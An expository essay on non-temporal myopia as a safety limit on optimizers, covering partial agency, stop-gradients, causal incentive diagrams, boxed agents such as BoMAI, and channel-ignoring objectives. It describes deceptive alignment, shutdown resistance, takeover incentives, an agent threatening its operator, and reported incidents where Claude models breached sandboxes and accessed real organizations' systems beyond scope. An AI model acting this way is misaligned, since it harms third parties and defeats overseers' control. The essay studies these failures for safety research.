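# Non-temporal kinds of myopia and whether they limit dangerous optimization

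## What it means to limit an optimizer in ways other than time

An optimizer is a system that selects actions or outputs because they score highly on some objective. A chess program is an optimizer, and so is the software that chooses which stories a news site shows each reader. AI safety researchers call an optimizer myopic if it ignores some of its effects on the world when it chooses. In the best-known kind of myopia, the optimizer ignores the future. In other kinds, it ignores distant places, particular chains of cause and effect, or how other agents will react. The motive is much the same for all of them, since an optimizer that considers all its effects may find a use for ones its designers never intended.

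A news site that scores its recommender on clicks intends it to learn what each reader likes, but the recommender can also raise its score by narrowing readers' interests. Someone who likes two kinds of story equally will skip about half of the recommendations if the recommender can only guess which kind they want that day, while someone who reads only one kind will click on nearly everything. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, credit this worry to Stuart Russell and explain that a better reward function is a poor remedy because somebody would have to specify which preferences readers ought to have. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a learning algorithm did find the polarizing strategy.

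The recommender changes opinions because doing so helps it get clicks, not because its objective includes them. Other steps that help an optimizer reach its objective are more worrying. More resources help with most tasks, and a system cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, so a capable optimizer with a harmless-looking task may still have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. If its aims differ from its developers' aims, it may also have reason to deceive them by behaving well during training in order to reach deployment, where it has more freedom. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Myopia looked promising because deceiving in this way means giving something up now for a later gain, and a system that places no value on later outcomes has no reason to do that.

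### Myopia without a clock

Evan Hubinger (2019) made this argument about deception in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, where corrigibility means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it. The word "myopic" covered more than short time horizons from the start, because such an agent would disregard the person reading the answer and the computer it runs on, as well as later questions.

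*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) tries to work out the broader idea behind myopia, though Demski warns that his intuitions are very rough. He calls an agent partial if it optimizes through some of its channels of influence but not others, whereas a full agent would use them all. An agent that steeply discounts the future is partial, as is an AI that respects its off button when it could disable it. More surprisingly, anyone who tries to hold true beliefs is also partial. A forecaster who predicts rain and sees sunshine changes the forecast rather than the weather, although either change would make the two match. Demski calls this property directionality.

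In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) named the narrow case time-limited myopia and treated it as one member of a broader class. The other, non-temporal kinds leave out effects for reasons other than when those effects happen. Neither kind of limit implies the other. A recommender with a one-day horizon may still affect its readers in any way within that day, because a horizon doesn't limit the size of an effect. An agent could also plan decades ahead while giving no weight to its plans' effects on people's opinions.

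Demski later tried to capture myopia with a table of weights. Let $f_n(i)$ be the weight that an agent's $n$th decision gives to the $i$th reward. If the weights depend on $i$ alone, all the agent's decisions serve one goal. If $f_n(i)$ is 1 when $i = n$ and 0 otherwise, each decision serves only its own immediate reward, so the agent will take a larger reward on Monday even if that reduces Tuesday's. This works reasonably well for limits in time, but it fails for a predictor that picks among self-fulfilling prophecies, because the predictor collects its reward on the same step that it announces the prophecy. No choice of weights over rewards can rule out that behavior. Doing so requires a different formalism, one that can exclude a route by which the reward arrives.

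### Holding one argument fixed

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that improves a score, and the gradient is that direction. A stop-gradient is a rule that leaves one route from the parameters to the score out of the calculation. Demski explains it through game theory. Write an agent's payoff as $f(x, x)$, where $x$ is its strategy. The strategy appears twice because it matters twice: its first appearance stands for what the agent's moves do directly, its second for what other players do because they know the strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and at an equilibrium the agent maximizes over the first argument while taking the second as given:

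$$x^* \in \arg\max_x f(x, x^*)$$

A full optimizer would instead look for the $x$ that makes $f(x, x)$ largest.

A textbook example from economics shows how much the difference can matter. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. One firm produces $x$. Its rival expects it to produce $z$ and responds with the most profitable reply, $(1-z)/2$. The firm's profit is then

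$$f(x, z) = x\left(1 - x - \frac{1-z}{2}\right)$$

A firm that treats $z$ as fixed does best by producing $(1+z)/4$. This output matches what the rival expects only at $x = z = 1/3$, where the firm earns $1/9$. A firm that also counts the rival's reaction maximizes $f(x,x) = x(1-x)/2$, so it produces $1/2$ and earns $1/8$.

A stop-gradient learner that starts at the better point moves away from it. While the rival still expects $1/2$, the learner can raise its profit to $9/64$ by cutting output to $3/8$, so it does. The rival then expands, the learner adjusts again, and the process settles at $1/3$. The learner ends with less profit than it started with, although every adjustment was an improvement given what the rival expected at the time. Demski makes the same point with chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. An agent whose opponents know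 its strategy can win more often by going straight with a higher probability than the equilibrium calculation gives. Demski says that training an agent to ignore this is a strange thing to do if the aim is the highest reward.

Putting a stop-gradient on the second argument may be sensible if the aim is a tolerable recommender. Suppose the second argument represents readers' tastes, as shaped by earlier recommendations. The recommender then serves the tastes it finds and adapts when they change. Its recommendations still change those tastes, and the stop-gradient only removes the pressure to change them in profitable ways.

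### Separate episodes, and what training leaves behind

An episode is a stretch of actions that share one reward, and training procedures usually treat episodes as independent of one another. That independence is a property of the environment. It is different from myopia, which concerns what an agent considers or what its training signal reflects.

Suppose each session on the news site is one episode. If every reader visits only once and nothing the recommender does can affect later sessions, a recommender that optimizes for all future clicks behaves the same as one that optimizes only for clicks in the current session, so tests in that setting cannot distinguish them. If readers return, the far-sighted recommender has an incentive to influence them in ways that increase later clicks. Myopia can also exist without separate episodes. A system that predicts the next item in one endless sequence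 is myopic if it optimizes each prediction separately and never sacrifices accuracy on one item to make later ones easier to predict. Such a system can still use a long history of earlier items to make its predictions.

Xu and Hubinger also distinguish myopic training, in which the training signal ignores certain effects, from myopic cognition, in which the trained agent's own reasoning ignores them. They use "reward" for what the agent receives in training and "utility" for what the agent itself tries to increase. The problem is that the two can differ. For example, an editor might grade each recommendation as soon as a system makes it, according to how much good the editor expects it to do over the next year. The training signal covers only one step, but the system that scores best may well be the one that forecasts the year most accurately, and a system that can forecast a year ahead has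 most of what it needs to plan that far ahead.

Xu and Hubinger concede that proof of myopic cognition would not be enough by itself. Any sequence of actions, however bad, maximizes some myopic utility function. An agent could myopically pursue doing well in training, and so look perfect until training ended. They think this is unlikely in practice, because doing well in training is a more complicated goal than most that training would instil.

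### Causal diagrams and the incentive test

To say exactly which effects a limit removes, we need some way to map them. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs without loops whose nodes are decisions, utilities and ordinary variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the recommender's diagram, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to clicks, because good matches attract clicks. Another runs from the posts to the reader's later opinions, and a third runs from those opinions to clicks.

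An early version of the method, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), picked out the variables that a decision-maker would gain from manipulating at will. This definition is too broad. As *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out, it implies that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. That paper therefore asks which variables an agent is both able and willing to control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the incentive to control such a variable an instrumental control incentive.

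The definition rests on a counterfactual. Let $X_d$ be the value that a variable $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision kept its effects along every other route. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some situation $s$ that can actually arise and some alternative decision $d$ give

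$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid s] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid s]$$

To apply this to the recommender, we keep the posts the same, substitute the opinions that different posts would have produced, and check whether the expected number of clicks changes.

The diagram gives a first answer without this computation. Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The diagram permits an incentive on attendance because the decision affects attendance, which affects results. It permits none on student illness because, although illness affects results, the decision does not affect illness. The reader's later opinions, like attendance, lie on a path from the decision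 to a utility, so the recommender may have an incentive to control them.

The theorem is much stronger when there is no path, because then no probabilities or payoffs can create an incentive. When there is a path, some probabilities and payoffs would create one, but the real ones might not. The test also depends on drawing the right arrows, which is harder than it sounds. For a recommender scored on *predicted* clicks, *Discovering Agents* (2022) finds that the test's result depends on how the designers obtained the prediction model. A variable can also change a great deal even if nothing has an incentive to change it, so cutting the path from opinions to utility leaves the posts' effect on opinions unchanged.

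### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

Causal diagrams cover influence that travels along arrows. Some decision theories also include other kinds of influence, and the standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the problem to compare three theories.

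Causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action with the best causal consequences. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds \$1,000 either way, so CDT takes both.

An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Learning that it had taken only the opaque box would mean an expected \$990,000, compared with \$11,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes only the opaque box.

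Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and selects the output that would be best if it occurred everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. The predictor has in effect run a copy of the procedure, so an FDT agent also takes one box. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation does not come from anything like a copy. In one example, a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. A standard EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and therefore of cancer. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not predict anyone's reasoning.

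Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one that looks best by the agent's beliefs before it has observed anything. Even if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, it takes only the box containing it, because the predictor fills that box for agents with this policy. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), considers this a plain mistake. Taking both boxes guarantees \$1,000 more, and in his view, the fact that one-boxers mostly leave richer does not make their choice rational.

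Whichever decision theory is right, CDT differs from EDT and FDT in holding the prediction fixed, much as a stop-gradient holds a variable fixed. If the payoff is $f(\text{action}, \text{prediction})$ and the predictor never errs, CDT maximizes over the action with the prediction fixed and gets \$1,000. EDT and FDT compare only the cases in which action and prediction agree, and get \$1,000,000. Demski therefore ranks CDT as the more partial theory. A safety measure that limits causal influence may not constrain an agent that also counts non-causal influence. For this reason, Xu and Hubinger treat decision-theoretic myopia as separate from time-limited myopia, since agents with the shortest possible horizons might still cooperate across time steps if they expect to reason alike.

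### Where a limit can sit

There are at least four places to put a limit, and the choice affects what could undo it.

- **The actions available.** The site can let its recommender choose only from stories that an editor has approved. This holds whatever the recommender's objective is, provided that no permitted action opens a way around the list. Setting up a subagent, a separate program to which the restriction does not apply, would be one such way.
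- **The objective.** The site can refuse to count clicks that come about through changed opinions. The recommender could still change opinions, and would gain nothing by it. This works only if the objective the designers wrote down is the one the trained system actually pursues.
- **The agent's model of the world.** A system that does not represent readers as changeable cannot plan to change them. Hubinger's 2019 proposal belongs here: he imagined a stop-gradient inside the agent's own world model, which its search would not optimize through, and hoped that overseers could verify it by inspection.
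- **The selection process.** Designers can arrange training so that effects of a certain kind never come back as reward. This is myopic training, with the gap between reward and utility that comes with it.

A narrow enough objective removes an agent's need for a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can lack such a model and still be optimal for every goal that must be achieved in its next step. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to land in the target states. Its choices reveal a ranking of actions, which puts no useful bound on the underlying probabilities. If all actions are equally likely to succeed, for instance, it could pick any of them, and its choice would not show how likely success was. The agent may still have a model even though it doesn't need one.

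Proposals also differ in which effects they exclude. Some confine an agent's concern, or its effects, to a region of space. Some delete chosen causal channels from the objective, as with the clicks above. Some designs make predictors ignore the effects of their own predictions, or make agents disregard their influence on other agents. Others cap, for instance, the resources an agent may use, the side effects it may have or the effort it may put into searching for a plan.

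### Demski's puzzle

A general doubt applies to all of these proposals, and Demski states it as a paradox. Evolution, markets and machine learning all select for whatever scores well. Suppose a designer builds a selection process that rewards success through some channels and neither rewards nor punishes the use of others. An agent that found a way to raise its score through one of those other channels would do better than its rivals and spread. Demski says he used to expect full agency in the long run for roughly this reason, and saw attempts to engineer partial agency as a fight against immense pressure.

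Yet partial agents are common. People mostly fit their beliefs to the world. Evolution favors genes that help their carriers relative to others, even at a cost to the population as a whole. *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that content recommenders and GPS navigators are somewhat goal-directed and show no drive to preserve themselves.

Demski tentatively proposes that selection produces partial agency by default, because learning has to match feedback to behavior and does so locally. In supervised training, where a network learns from examples with known answers, the network might be able to make the next question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to the current one. Feedback on the next question strengthens whichever parts of the network answered it well, and those need not be the parts that made it easy. The parts that made it easy are penalized for the worse answer,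 while other parts benefit from the easier question without that penalty and displace them over time. Manipulation survives only if the same parts happen to do both jobs. Reinforcement learning is different because it is designed to credit earlier actions with later rewards.

In reply to Demski's essay, Rohin Shah traced the effect to learning algorithms that treat each data point as an independent draw. Demski was at first inclined to agree, then noticed that the parasite argument also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that makes no such assumption. Wei Dai objected that a supervised learner might come to optimize the number in memory that records its error. It could answer each question without considering the next and still overwrite that number once it was capable enough. Such a learner would have myopia without directionality, and Demski accepted that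 the two are not equivalent.

Hubinger doubted that training would produce such an intricate goal, but he worried that a full agent could behave like a myopic one during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is being deceptive, and that selection would then keep it. A full agent may also be the simpler program, since a partial agent needs an exception built into its reasoning. Shah was pessimistic because he expected that once a model could reason about its situation, it would notice the gains it had been passing up, and would move toward full agency if it was really trying to maximize some simple function of how the world goes.

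Demski concedes much of this. If a network develops an optimizer inside itself, one coherent structure gets all the credit, and the parasites that were supposed to limit manipulation can no longer compete. He claims only that training can favor partial agents as long as the rules of the game stay intact. This explains reasonably well why today's recommenders don't scheme to protect themselves, but it is much less reassuring about a system that can understand the rules and change them.

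## Confining an agent's concern or effects to a region of space

A powerful optimizer would be less alarming if it cared about nothing beyond one room. Nick Bostrom called this idea domesticity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought it extremely difficult to specify how a superintelligent AI should behave in the world at large, but perhaps feasible to do so for one particular situation. Designers could then give it motives to "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context" (quoted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, 2014). The classic example is an oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Bostrom had already studied oracles with Armstrong and Sandberg in *Thinking Inside the Box*.

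Yudkowsky (2016) has a similar aim in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. He describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out short-term goals its users choose and makes no long-range plans of its own. It should be able to paint all cars pink without filling the rest of the future with pink cars. He treats a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

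Designers could try to confine an agent to a region by giving it a utility function that counts only what happens there, by building a barrier that keeps its effects from getting out, or by telling it to stay inside. These methods are easy to confuse, but they limit different things. An agent whose utility function covers only the region may still act anywhere on Earth. A barrier limits the agent's effects even if the agent cares about the whole planet. Telling the agent to stay inside doesn't change what it can reach and may not change what it values.

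### An agent that cares about one room

Consider a heating controller whose utility is the number of hours in a year during which one room is at 21 °C:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{8760} u(R_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the state of the room in hour $t$, and $u$ is 1 if the temperature is right and 0 if it isn't. The formula includes nothing outside the room, but the heater runs on electricity, so a causal path leads from the power grid to the room's temperature. Another path starts with anyone who might come in and open a window. If the controller can influence the grid or those people, then by the incentive test for causal diagrams it may have an incentive to control them.

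Suppose power cuts would deprive the controller of 20 of the year's 8,760 hours, leaving it with 8,740. It could instead try to take over the local grid. It would get all 8,760 hours if it succeeded and none if it failed, because the owners would then turn the heating off for good. The attempt gives more expected hours than doing nothing if its chance of success is above 8,740/8,760, or about 99.8%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the owners will turn the heating off halfway through the year anyway, and that a successful takeover would let the controller stop them. Doing nothing then gives only about 8,303 expected hours, so the attempt is better at any chance of success above roughly 95%.

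Only the risk of failure restrains this controller, and that risk shrinks as the controller becomes more capable. Its narrow concern may even make matters worse, because it loses no points if the takeover blacks out the rest of the town. An agent that cared about the town would at least weigh that damage.

The controller might not stop once the room was warm, because it can never be quite certain that the room is warm and will stay that way. The thermometer may be faulty, or a fuse may blow, so one more safeguard always adds a little to the expected score. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* raises the same problem for oracles, since making sure of an answer could take vast resources. In *Superintelligence 14*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity would be easier than specifying values directly, because Bostrom had already explained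 why even modest goals cause trouble.

*Locality of goals* proposes measuring how local a goal is by the size of the smallest ball around the system that contains everything we would need to inspect to check whether the system has achieved the goal. The ball is tiny if the goal is for a sensor to read 23, larger if the goal is for a room to be at 23 °C, and the size of the Earth if the goal is for nobody to die of cancer. An Alignment Newsletter summary printed with *Locality of goals* associates extremely local goals with tampering, where a system fakes its own inputs, and extremely nonlocal goals with acquiring resources.

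The heating controller doesn't fit this division well, because its goal is local but it still has a use for the power grid. The ball contains what we must inspect, but the agent's incentives depend on everything that can affect its contents. Even the sensor goal gives a capable system some reason to guard the sensor against people who might unplug it.

The region is also hard to define. A commenter on *Locality of goals* objected that somebody could carry the room thousands of kilometers away, and the ball would then have to stretch that far too. Tying the region to the room might give the controller a reason to move the room somewhere warmer, but if the region is a fixed set of coordinates, the controller's goal no longer covers the room once somebody else moves it.

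### Isolation and time

An agent with a regional utility has an incentive to affect the outside world only if its actions can have effects that leave the region and then return to change something its utility counts. If no effects can leave, the agent can't make use of the outside world. If effects can leave but none can return before scoring ends, the agent can still change the outside world but gains nothing by doing so. A regional utility therefore removes this incentive only if the region is causally isolated, in at least one direction, until scoring ends.

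A short enough horizon provides isolation by itself, because round trips take time. Physics even offers a guarantee. Nothing travels faster than light, so an effect can reach an object at distance $d$ and return within time $T$ only if

$$2d \le cT$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Unfortunately, this guarantee is of little use. Light covers about 300,000 km in a second, so an agent with a one-second horizon could in principle exploit anything within 150,000 km, which includes the whole Earth. Ruling out everything more than a kilometer away would require a horizon of less than seven millionths of a second.

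Most useful round trips are much slower than this. Persuading an engineer to rewire a substation, for example, might take weeks. But a program with a network connection can get a reply from another continent in a fraction of a second, so a horizon of minutes does little to isolate it. If a wall prevents such exchanges for eight hours, the agent can work on an eight-hour task without gaining a reason to interfere outside.

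The wall isn't enough by itself either. An agent that values what happens after the door opens could behave well inside, persuade a visitor to do something for it, and benefit a week later.

### A sealed room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which combines physical confinement with a short horizon. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step counts as a reward of 0. The next episode can't begin until an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

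BoMAI chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. That reward is already fixed by the time any of its actions can affect the outside world, so taking over the world would not increase it.

BoMAI's box only has to hold until the scoring is over, whereas people usually imagine a box that must permanently contain an AI that wants to escape. The operator then leaves and may act on what BoMAI has told him, so its effects on the world can be large, but the design removes BoMAI's stake in them.

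In Cohen and colleagues' design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a layer of concrete, another near-vacuum, and a second layer of concrete with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They rate the resulting danger to the operator as much smaller than a coal miner's. They also consider whether he could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and dismiss the idea because a person blocks only about one every few years. Their main worry is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They sketch a way to cancel and mask it but leave the engineering unsolved. They aim to keep leaks below a chosen number of bits, not at zero.

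### What BoMAI has to learn

The causal diagram for this room permits no incentive to control the outside world. That would be enough to rule out the incentive if BoMAI knew the diagram, but it has to learn how its world works from experience. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, everything BoMAI has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number that the operator enters or the number that the computer stores. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that would later overwrite that number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with nice properties is not enough to show that an agent will behave well.

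Their remedy is a bias toward world-models that need little memory. A world-model here is a program that predicts BoMAI's observations and rewards. Between episodes the program may use unlimited memory, but during an episode it has only $\ell$ cells. Its prior weight, which is how plausible BoMAI considers it before seeing any evidence, includes a factor of

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

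A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can do all its calculations about that world after the episode ends. A program in which outside events alter the current episode's reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. If $\beta$ is 1/2, twenty extra cells make a program about a million times less plausible, other things being equal. If two programs make identical predictions about everything BoMAI observes, no amount of evidence will change their relative plausibility.

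BoMAI plans with whichever program is currently most probable. Cohen and colleagues call a program benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused. An agent that plans with a benign program sees no advantage in influencing the outside world. Writing $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the program that BoMAI uses in episode $i$, their safety theorem is

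$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\exists\, i_0 \;\; \forall\, i > i_0 : \; \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

If the memory penalty is harsh enough, then with probability as close to 1 as we like, BoMAI always plans with a benign program from some episode onward.

As evidence accumulates, the program BoMAI uses becomes accurate about the consequences of BoMAI's actual behavior. The proof then uses a lemma showing that, with a harsh enough penalty, this program will probably end up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. So if every accurate program that isn't benign needs more memory than that, BoMAI must eventually use a benign one.

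BoMAI calls on a human mentor to choose its actions in some episodes, and does so less and less as it learns. A companion theorem shows that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, so the safety result doesn't depend on the agent performing poorly.

### How much the theorem needs

The true environment must be among the programs that BoMAI considers. Cohen and colleagues can ensure this by including every computable world, but BoMAI then has to simulate the whole world alongside countless alternatives, which no computer could do. They present BoMAI as a theoretical model that might guide practical designs later, much as the minimax method for searching game trees came before strong chess programs.

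The theorem also assumes that an accurate program which isn't benign always uses more memory than the truth. The result depends mainly on this assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful neural-network agents in ten standard test environments and used the width of each network's largest layer as a proxy for memory. Agents in larger environments generally had wider networks, from 8 or 20 units in the smallest environments to 1,600 in one of the largest. But two environments of the same nominal size had networks of 400 and 1,600 units, so something other than size clearly mattered. The comparison also mixes unrelated environments, whereas the assumption concerns one environment with and without an extra part. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

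The memory assumption also depends on the walls. If information from outside could reach the room during an episode, any perfectly accurate program would have to keep track of the outside world during that time, and the penalty would no longer favor programs that treat the outside world as frozen. Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even granting all this, the result holds only in the limit. It gives no value for $i_0$, so an operator can't use it to determine whether the tenth episode is safe, or even the ten-thousandth. A harsher penalty also lowers the true program's starting weight, so BoMAI may take longer to find it. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe anyway, because BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This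 is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but less reassuring for a system already trained on most of the internet. BoMAI's horizon is also part of its algorithm, whereas a trained network may not adopt the horizon its designers chose for its training.

The operator remains inside the region that BoMAI cares about. BoMAI therefore has a reason to give him convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that he can tell right answers from wrong ones. It could also threaten to cause damage outside the region unless he gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat, since it doesn't care about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by going home and doing nothing. That seems right if he knows which of his actions would carry out the threat. But they admit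 that he could serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it.

### Telling the agent where it is

Developers usually test today's AI agents in software sandboxes, which should cut them off from the internet, and describe the setting in a written prompt. Nobody runs these agents in a room like BoMAI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the sandbox and the prompt both failed as safeguards. Anthropic had given its Claude models exercises that involved finding a secret on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

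None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the agents were not ignoring an order to stay inside. They had no explicit boundary and a false description of their surroundings. The false description may have made things worse. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, kept interpreting signs of the real internet as parts of an elaborate simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

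Anthropic later tested explicit boundaries by replaying parts of the incidents with added text. Without a reminder of the exercise's scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company and had assumed that it had permission. It interacted with the target in about 69% of unedited replays. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

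So the models did respond to stated boundaries, at least when the boundaries were clear and recent, but the need to complete the task could outweigh them. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing goals beyond its assigned exercise, and the models often went out of bounds because they had no way to finish inside. One model lost its target machine when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. In replays from around that point, the model gave up every time if its instructions allowed it to quit without penalty. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work.

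Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and models that concluded the setting was fake were right. But the problem also occurred outside simulations and misconfigured sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately turned on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

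None of this tests an agent whose utility is regional, because nobody had trained these models to value only what happened inside the exercise. Their good behavior after a reminder suggests that they gave some weight to permission as well as to the secret. An agent that valued only the secret would be in the same position as the heating controller. It would leave the exercise whenever a route through the outside world improved its chances, and an instruction to stay would matter only if disobeying it could make the agent lose the secret.

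The incidents aren't evidence against BoMAI's theorem either, because the theorem assumes that the confinement works. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

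## Removing chosen causal channels from the objective

Designers who can't isolate an agent from the world may still be able to change its objective so that effects through one chosen channel don't count. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, gave an early formal version of this idea and credited it to Chris Olah. In the motivating example, a program computes an AI's reward, and the AI should seek high reward while ignoring anything it could gain by rewriting the program.

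Let $A$ be the AI's action, $B$ the variable that the AI should not try to influence, and $C$ the outcome, which has utility $U(C)$. Taylor's formula draws the action twice. A draw from a distribution $d$ determines $B$, and a separate draw from $d'$ determines everything else:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid \mathrm{do}(A'), \mathrm{do}(B))$$

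Writing $\mathrm{do}(B)$ means that something outside the system sets $B$, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The AI's behavior $d$ is optimal if no alternative scores higher against it:

$$d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d')$$

This has the same form as the equilibrium condition in Demski's account of stop-gradients, with $B$ in place of the other players. A solution always exists, but it can be strange.

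In Taylor's test case, the AI can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first, and 0 for making paperclips. No single action is optimal. Making ten paperclips leads people to press the button, in which case the AI should have shut down. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it should have made paperclips.

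If the probability of a press is $p$, shutting down is worth $10p$ and making ten paperclips is worth $10(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, so the AI chooses between them at random. It has no reason to press or destroy the button, as intended. It expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0, because each action leads to the button state in which that action is worthless. The AI doesn't count this loss, because ignoring a causal channel also means ignoring any losses through it.

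The formula also discards useful evidence. A commenter on Taylor's post imagined a coin toss that determines whether people will press the button. The AI sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is valuable only if they press it, or a staple, which is valuable only if they don't. The AI should use the coin to choose, but the formula treats the button as something set from outside, so the AI learns nothing about it from the coin and always makes whichever product has the higher value. By the same logic, an AI could see clear signs that people were about to shut it down and do nothing to prepare.

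Earlier work had the narrower aim of making an AI indifferent to shutdown. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed adjusting an AI's utilities so that it expects the same amount whether or not a chosen event happens. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied this to a shutdown button by compensating the agent for any utility it would lose from a press. Until someone presses the button, such an agent behaves as if nobody ever will, so it won't use any resources to make the machines it builds obey the button. It may also manipulate when the button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press raises its expected utility to 10.

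The arm works because the agent calculates what to expect *given* that nobody presses the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) compare this with a version based on Taylor's idea, in which the agent considers what would happen if something outside it set the button to pressed or to unpressed. In this version, the coin has even odds whatever the agent builds, so the arm is useless. The agent also prepares for both cases, which gives it a reason to build machines that obey. But neither version gives it a reason to tell the person in charge what they need to know to press the button at the right time.

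*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a simpler rule that determines $B$ from a fixed default distribution over actions instead of the AI's own behavior. This rule doesn't require an equilibrium, but the default may be unrealistic. Taylor replied that if the default is to act at random, and random actions never lead people to press the button, the AI will be sure that nobody will press it and won't check whether anyone does.

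### Delicate state and the default action

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* also relies on a default, and extends the approach to decisions with consequences over many steps. It divides the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. Delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. For a recommender, this could be readers' opinions. An asset's price may be delicate because manipulating it is illegal. The program that computes an agent's reward is delicate because, once altered, it may no longer penalize the agent for the change. The robust part is everything designers are willing to let the agent influence on purpose, such as how often readers visit.

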